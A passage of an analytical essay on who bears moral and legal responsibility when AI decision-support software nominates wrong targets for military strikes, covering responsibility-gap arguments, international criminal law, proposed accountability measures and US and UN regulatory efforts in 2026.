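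Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target, that the commander cannot control what it chooses, and that nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths.

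The colonel could predict that the looser threshold would add about 29,100 outsiders to the list, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would flag this particular baker. Not knowing their names doesn't excuse him, just as it wouldn't excuse someone who drops bricks from a bridge onto a motorway. Sparrow's argument also fits this case badly because three people made decisions after the software produced the score and before the bomb was dropped. If their approval was only a formality, somebody had arranged the work to make it one.

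A responsibility gap is more plausible when the error rate changes without warning. If a fault at a phone company forced thousands of people to replace their SIM cards overnight, the software might flag far more outsiders than it had in tests. Perhaps nobody would be to blame for the extra errors, at least until someone had time to notice them. But a shell with a hidden defect can also kill a bystander without anyone being at fault. In a 2022 article on responsibility gaps, Peter Königs asks those who believe in them to explain when AI creates a gap that ordinary machines do not. He also doubts that such a gap would be as troubling as critics suppose.

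In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He points out that punishment is only one way to hold someone responsible. The baker's relatives could demand that the colonel explain the threshold and change it, whether or not he deserves prison. They may well want more than an explanation, so Tigard's answer works better as an account of how people hold one another responsible than as a remedy.

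The lawyers Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer reject the responsibility gap on legal grounds in Verfassungsblog's *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (2024). They argue that programmers must select the training data carefully, commanders must make sure that people oversee the system properly, and operators must verify each target. Officials who fail to use the control they have cannot claim that they lacked it, and giving it up may itself break the law. This seems right for decision-support systems. In the baker's case, five people share responsibility, which makes it hard to settle what each is responsible for.

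### Too many people, or only the nearest one

When many people contribute to a policy, it is difficult to say who is morally responsible for its results. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. Instead, he proposed judging each official by what they contributed and whether they have a good excuse. "Someone else would have done it" is not a good excuse, and ignorance excuses an official only if they could not reasonably have known better.

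By that test the colonel has almost no excuse. The commander has a weak one, because a single question would have revealed the 40-second reviews. The analyst's excuse depends on whether anyone told him that the system would choose people to kill rather than people to watch. Sharing responsibility also doesn't reduce each person's part in it. If two men together push a third off a roof, each is fully responsible for the murder.

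The reviewer has the best excuse but is the most exposed to blame, since his name is on the approval. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builders, despite having had little control. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

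The military record is more mixed. In April 2024, Israeli forces killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in a strike that nobody has publicly linked to AI. The army dismissed two officers but only reprimanded three commanders above them, including the head of its Southern Command.

### Does responsibility move up to the threshold?

Kahn and colleagues, who blame organisations for telling their staff to trust an algorithm too much, would presumably blame the colonel first. He made one decision about a million people, and he had the error figures. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) describes a similar choice between false matches and missed ones in face recognition. The colonel cannot leave a programmer to decide how many missed fighters are worth one endangered civilian, because that is not a technical question.

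The colonel's responsibility still depends on what he expected others to do with the list. The looser threshold would be defensible if analysts were going to investigate every name. If he drew up a list of leads and someone else later sent it to the air force as a list of targets, that person made the more serious decision.

Looking further up the chain of command for the person responsible may also be a mistake, because control over a threshold need not go with rank. By B.'s account, officers in Gaza lowered the threshold on days when they were short of targets. In another army, a junior data specialist might lower it by moving a slider, and a general may not know that it has changed.

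The colonel is responsible for the errors he could expect, but the reviewer is still responsible for any he could see. If the reviewer recognised the baker's address and signed anyway, he would be fully responsible for that death, whatever the threshold.

### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

A criminal court would ask what each person intended or knew. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. For the consequences of an act, it is enough that the accused knew they would follow "in the ordinary course of events". ICC judges have read this phrase as requiring near-certainty, so recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is generally not enough for a conviction at the ICC.

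Other courts have accepted a lower standard. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" for attacks on civilians, and the ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets it to include recklessness. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this interpretation in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The UN experts' finding that the United States acted recklessly in Minab could therefore support a conviction under the lower standard but not the higher one, and neither covers ordinary carelessness.

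The colonel's case would test both. If the air force attacks 1,000 of the names he added, about 870 of its targets will be outsiders. A prosecutor could say he was practically certain that civilians would come under attack. His lawyer could reply that each strike was aimed at a supposed fighter, and that any commander who orders thousands of strikes knows some will hit the wrong person. If being certain that some strikes would hit civilians were enough for guilt, even the most careful generals would be guilty in any long war.

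That reply works much better when the error rate is low. If one name in ten is wrong, as the Israeli officers reported for Lavender, a commander can still believe that each target is probably a fighter, but the colonel cannot believe this of the names he added, because each is probably a civilian's. Even an error rate of one in ten does not make a strike lawful, since planners must still do everything feasible to verify the target. Whether accepting that rate is reckless would depend largely on how easily the army could have found the errors.

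No court has publicly decided how this applies to scoring software. The nearest precedents concern the accuracy of weapons. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, over rocket attacks on Zagreb. At the range his forces chose, the rockets could land about a kilometre from their target, and the judges treated firing them into a crowded city as an attack on civilians. In 2011 trial judges at the same tribunal used a 200-metre margin of error to decide which Croatian shells must have been aimed at civilians. The appeal judges rejected that figure in 2012 because the trial judges had not justified it, and acquitted two generals. A known error rate can help to prove a crime, but judges are unlikely to convict on that alone.

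### Commanders and states

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is also liable for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. This is of limited help in the baker's case because the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and the reviewer did not commit one if he was only careless. Software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime in his place. A commander who orders a strike can be guilty for his own part in it, but then the prosecutor has to prove the commander's own state of mind.

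A commander's responsibility therefore depends heavily on what he has learned from earlier strikes. He may honestly believe the list is sound after one mistaken strike, but ten reports of dead bakers and bus drivers put him on notice that it may not be. He won't get such reports if the army stops checking whom it has killed, which the officers who spoke about Gaza said happened with junior targets.

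As Verfassungsblog explains, a state is responsible for all the official acts of its armed forces and owes compensation if they violate the law of war. This rule, found in article 91 of Additional Protocol I and in customary law, doesn't require anyone to identify a guilty individual. If the army failed to take a feasible step to verify that the baker was a fighter, his relatives' state has a claim even if all five people in the chain are innocent of any crime.

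Enforcing that claim is difficult. States usually enjoy immunity in one another's courts, and the International Court of Justice needs their consent to hear a case. After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, it paid China $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the victims, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. But a baker's relatives cannot press their case the way China could.

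By late November 2026, no trial over a strike on a target nominated by a decision-support system had become public. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, but its public summary concerned starvation and other crimes and did not mention targeting software. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the court, which makes an ICC case over Minab very unlikely. Past practice suggests that an American prosecution is also unlikely. In 2015 an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

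### Deciding beforehand who answers for what

Because criminal law applies to so few mistaken strikes, most proposals try to settle who is responsible before anyone fires. Few have been tested in an army, so much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work with similar problems.

The simplest way to fix responsibility in advance is to put an officer's name on each threshold. He would sign for the score, the expected number of outsiders and the permitted use of the list. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June 2026, proposes something similar. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the bill would make one named commander legally accountable for each attack or type of attack. Some evidence suggests that such accountability changes behaviour. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found in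 2000 that students in a flight simulation made fewer automation errors if they expected to account for their overall performance or accuracy. Signing would take almost no staff time. But generals could choose a junior officer to take the blame, so the officer needs the power to refuse. He might also set the threshold very high to protect himself, and let more fighters go.

A daily limit on nominations per reviewer would give reviewers more time for each name. American rules already forbid laboratory technicians to screen more than 100 cervical smear slides a day, because hurried screeners had missed cancers. If an army had 50 reviewers and limited each to 20 names a day, they would need about 34 working days to get through the strict list of 33,700, and 67 for the looser one. That is a long delay in a war, and the limit doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use the time well. But it would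 force the colonel to weigh a longer list against his reviewers' hours before he lowers the threshold.

For each person, reviewers could also record what evidence other than the score shows that he is a member, and which innocent explanation they ruled out. At five minutes a name, this would add about 2,800 hours for the strict list. The evidence on checkbox forms is discouraging, since New York officers could justify a stop by ticking "furtive movements". A written sentence that names a source other than the phone would be harder to fake, though a tired reviewer could still copy and paste one.

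There is better evidence for planting errors. Airport scanners insert false images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, then show the screener whether he caught them. Searchers are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 per cent of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. In later work, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped searchers find more of the rare ones afterwards. A file about a suspected fighter is much harder to judge than a picture, so planted errors may help less in targeting.

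If one nomination in 20 were a false one planted to test reviewers, a reviewer with 20 names a day would face about one test a day. The army would have to invent convincing false files and make it technically impossible for any of them to reach an aircraft. It would then learn what share of errors its reviewers catch. If they catch only one in ten, the commander would know this and could no longer excuse himself by claiming that he relied on their review.

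Logs would record whether software nominated the target, which version and threshold it used, and what the reviewer opened and for how long. Investigators can do little without these logs, although the logs do not prevent mistakes. In Gaza, reports to senior commanders did not show whether a nomination came from an algorithm, and in the Minab case outsiders still cannot tell who saw the warnings. According to Just Security, Senate bills would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI and make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, but they give little guidance on what those records should contain. Storage is cheap, but a bigger problem is that every log could become evidence against the people who keep it, so they will have reasons to leave things out or to classify it.

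Investigations after strikes are the main way for an army to discover its real error rate. Afghanistan provides suggestive evidence of their value. NATO forces began to track civilian casualties in 2008 and tightened their rules on air strikes in 2009. UN figures show civilian deaths from air strikes falling from 552 in 2008 to 171 in 2010, even as the war grew. The tighter rules probably caused much of the fall, and commanders wrote them because they had learned of the problem from the casualty reports. Investigators need time and, ideally, access to the site, but an air force bombing enemy territory rarely has that access. Just Security notes that none of the Senate bills provides for post-strike reviews or investigations of harm to which AI contributed.

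### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not cover the software that draws up target lists. As Lyngaas reports, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the steps leading up to those decisions.

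Members of Congress have tried to use the annual defence bill to close this gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House provision that would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a big change. The Senate version would require that commanders and operators be able to supervise and stop the use of force by AI systems used in targeting. It would also require training staff to question the systems' output and creating a repository of failures. Just Security points out that the Senate version does not address the pace and scale of strikes. Congress usually votes on the final compromise between the two versions in December or January.

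The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that faulty operations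 may have resulted.

### The case for speed

Most of these measures slow an army down, and its officers have serious reasons to object. Whoever observes, decides and acts first in a battle has an advantage, and a missile launcher that survives because a review was unfinished may fire on a city. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent attention to autonomous targeting, concedes that AI can process information at a speed and scale no human team can match. Maven reportedly increased tenfold the number of targets that American forces could process in a day.

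Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told senators in May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating". His example, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, is an interceptor in space that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it releases decoys. That leaves no time for human review. Retired general Bill Bender told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he welcomed oversight but feared that Congress would be slow to loosen its restrictions as the software improved. In the magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, another retired general, Deptula, doubts that targeting procedures built for fighting insurgents would be much use in a war with China.

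These are good arguments for deciding quickly about missiles in flight and launchers on the move, but they give little reason to rush a strike on a baker who has slept in the same house for years. An army could require the slower checks for people at home and fixed buildings and exempt immediate threats, as long as someone other than the officer who is short of targets decides which threats are immediate.

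Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that circumstances determine which precautions are feasible, but that an army cannot legally use lack of time as an excuse if it chose a method of fighting that left no time for verification. This argument is persuasive where the army controls the pace, as it did on the first day in Iran, but weaker where the enemy's speed forces the choice.

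### The Red Cross and the United Nations

Human Rights Watch wrote that briefing for informal UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. The group wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they can guarantee, among other things, that people can trace how a system reached its output and that its users can mentally keep up with it. A complete halt would also remove software that spots civilians or protected buildings, so armies would lose some possible protection along with the danger.

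The ICRC has argued for years that AI tools should serve human decision-makers, not replace them. Its firmest recommendations concern autonomous weapons. It wants a binding treaty that bans those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

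On 21 November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a five-day conference in Geneva without starting the negotiations. They gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate". About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed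 opportunity.

Even a strong treaty on these terms might not cover the baker's case, in which two people approved the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the weapons under discussion can strike without anyone's approval. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision-support systems. States could add them to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or make no special rules for them. Adding them would use the diplomats' experience, but would give states that object to binding rules more to object to. Separate talks could deal directly with thresholds and review times, but they would start from the beginning, and the talks on autonomous weapons have already taken more than ten years.
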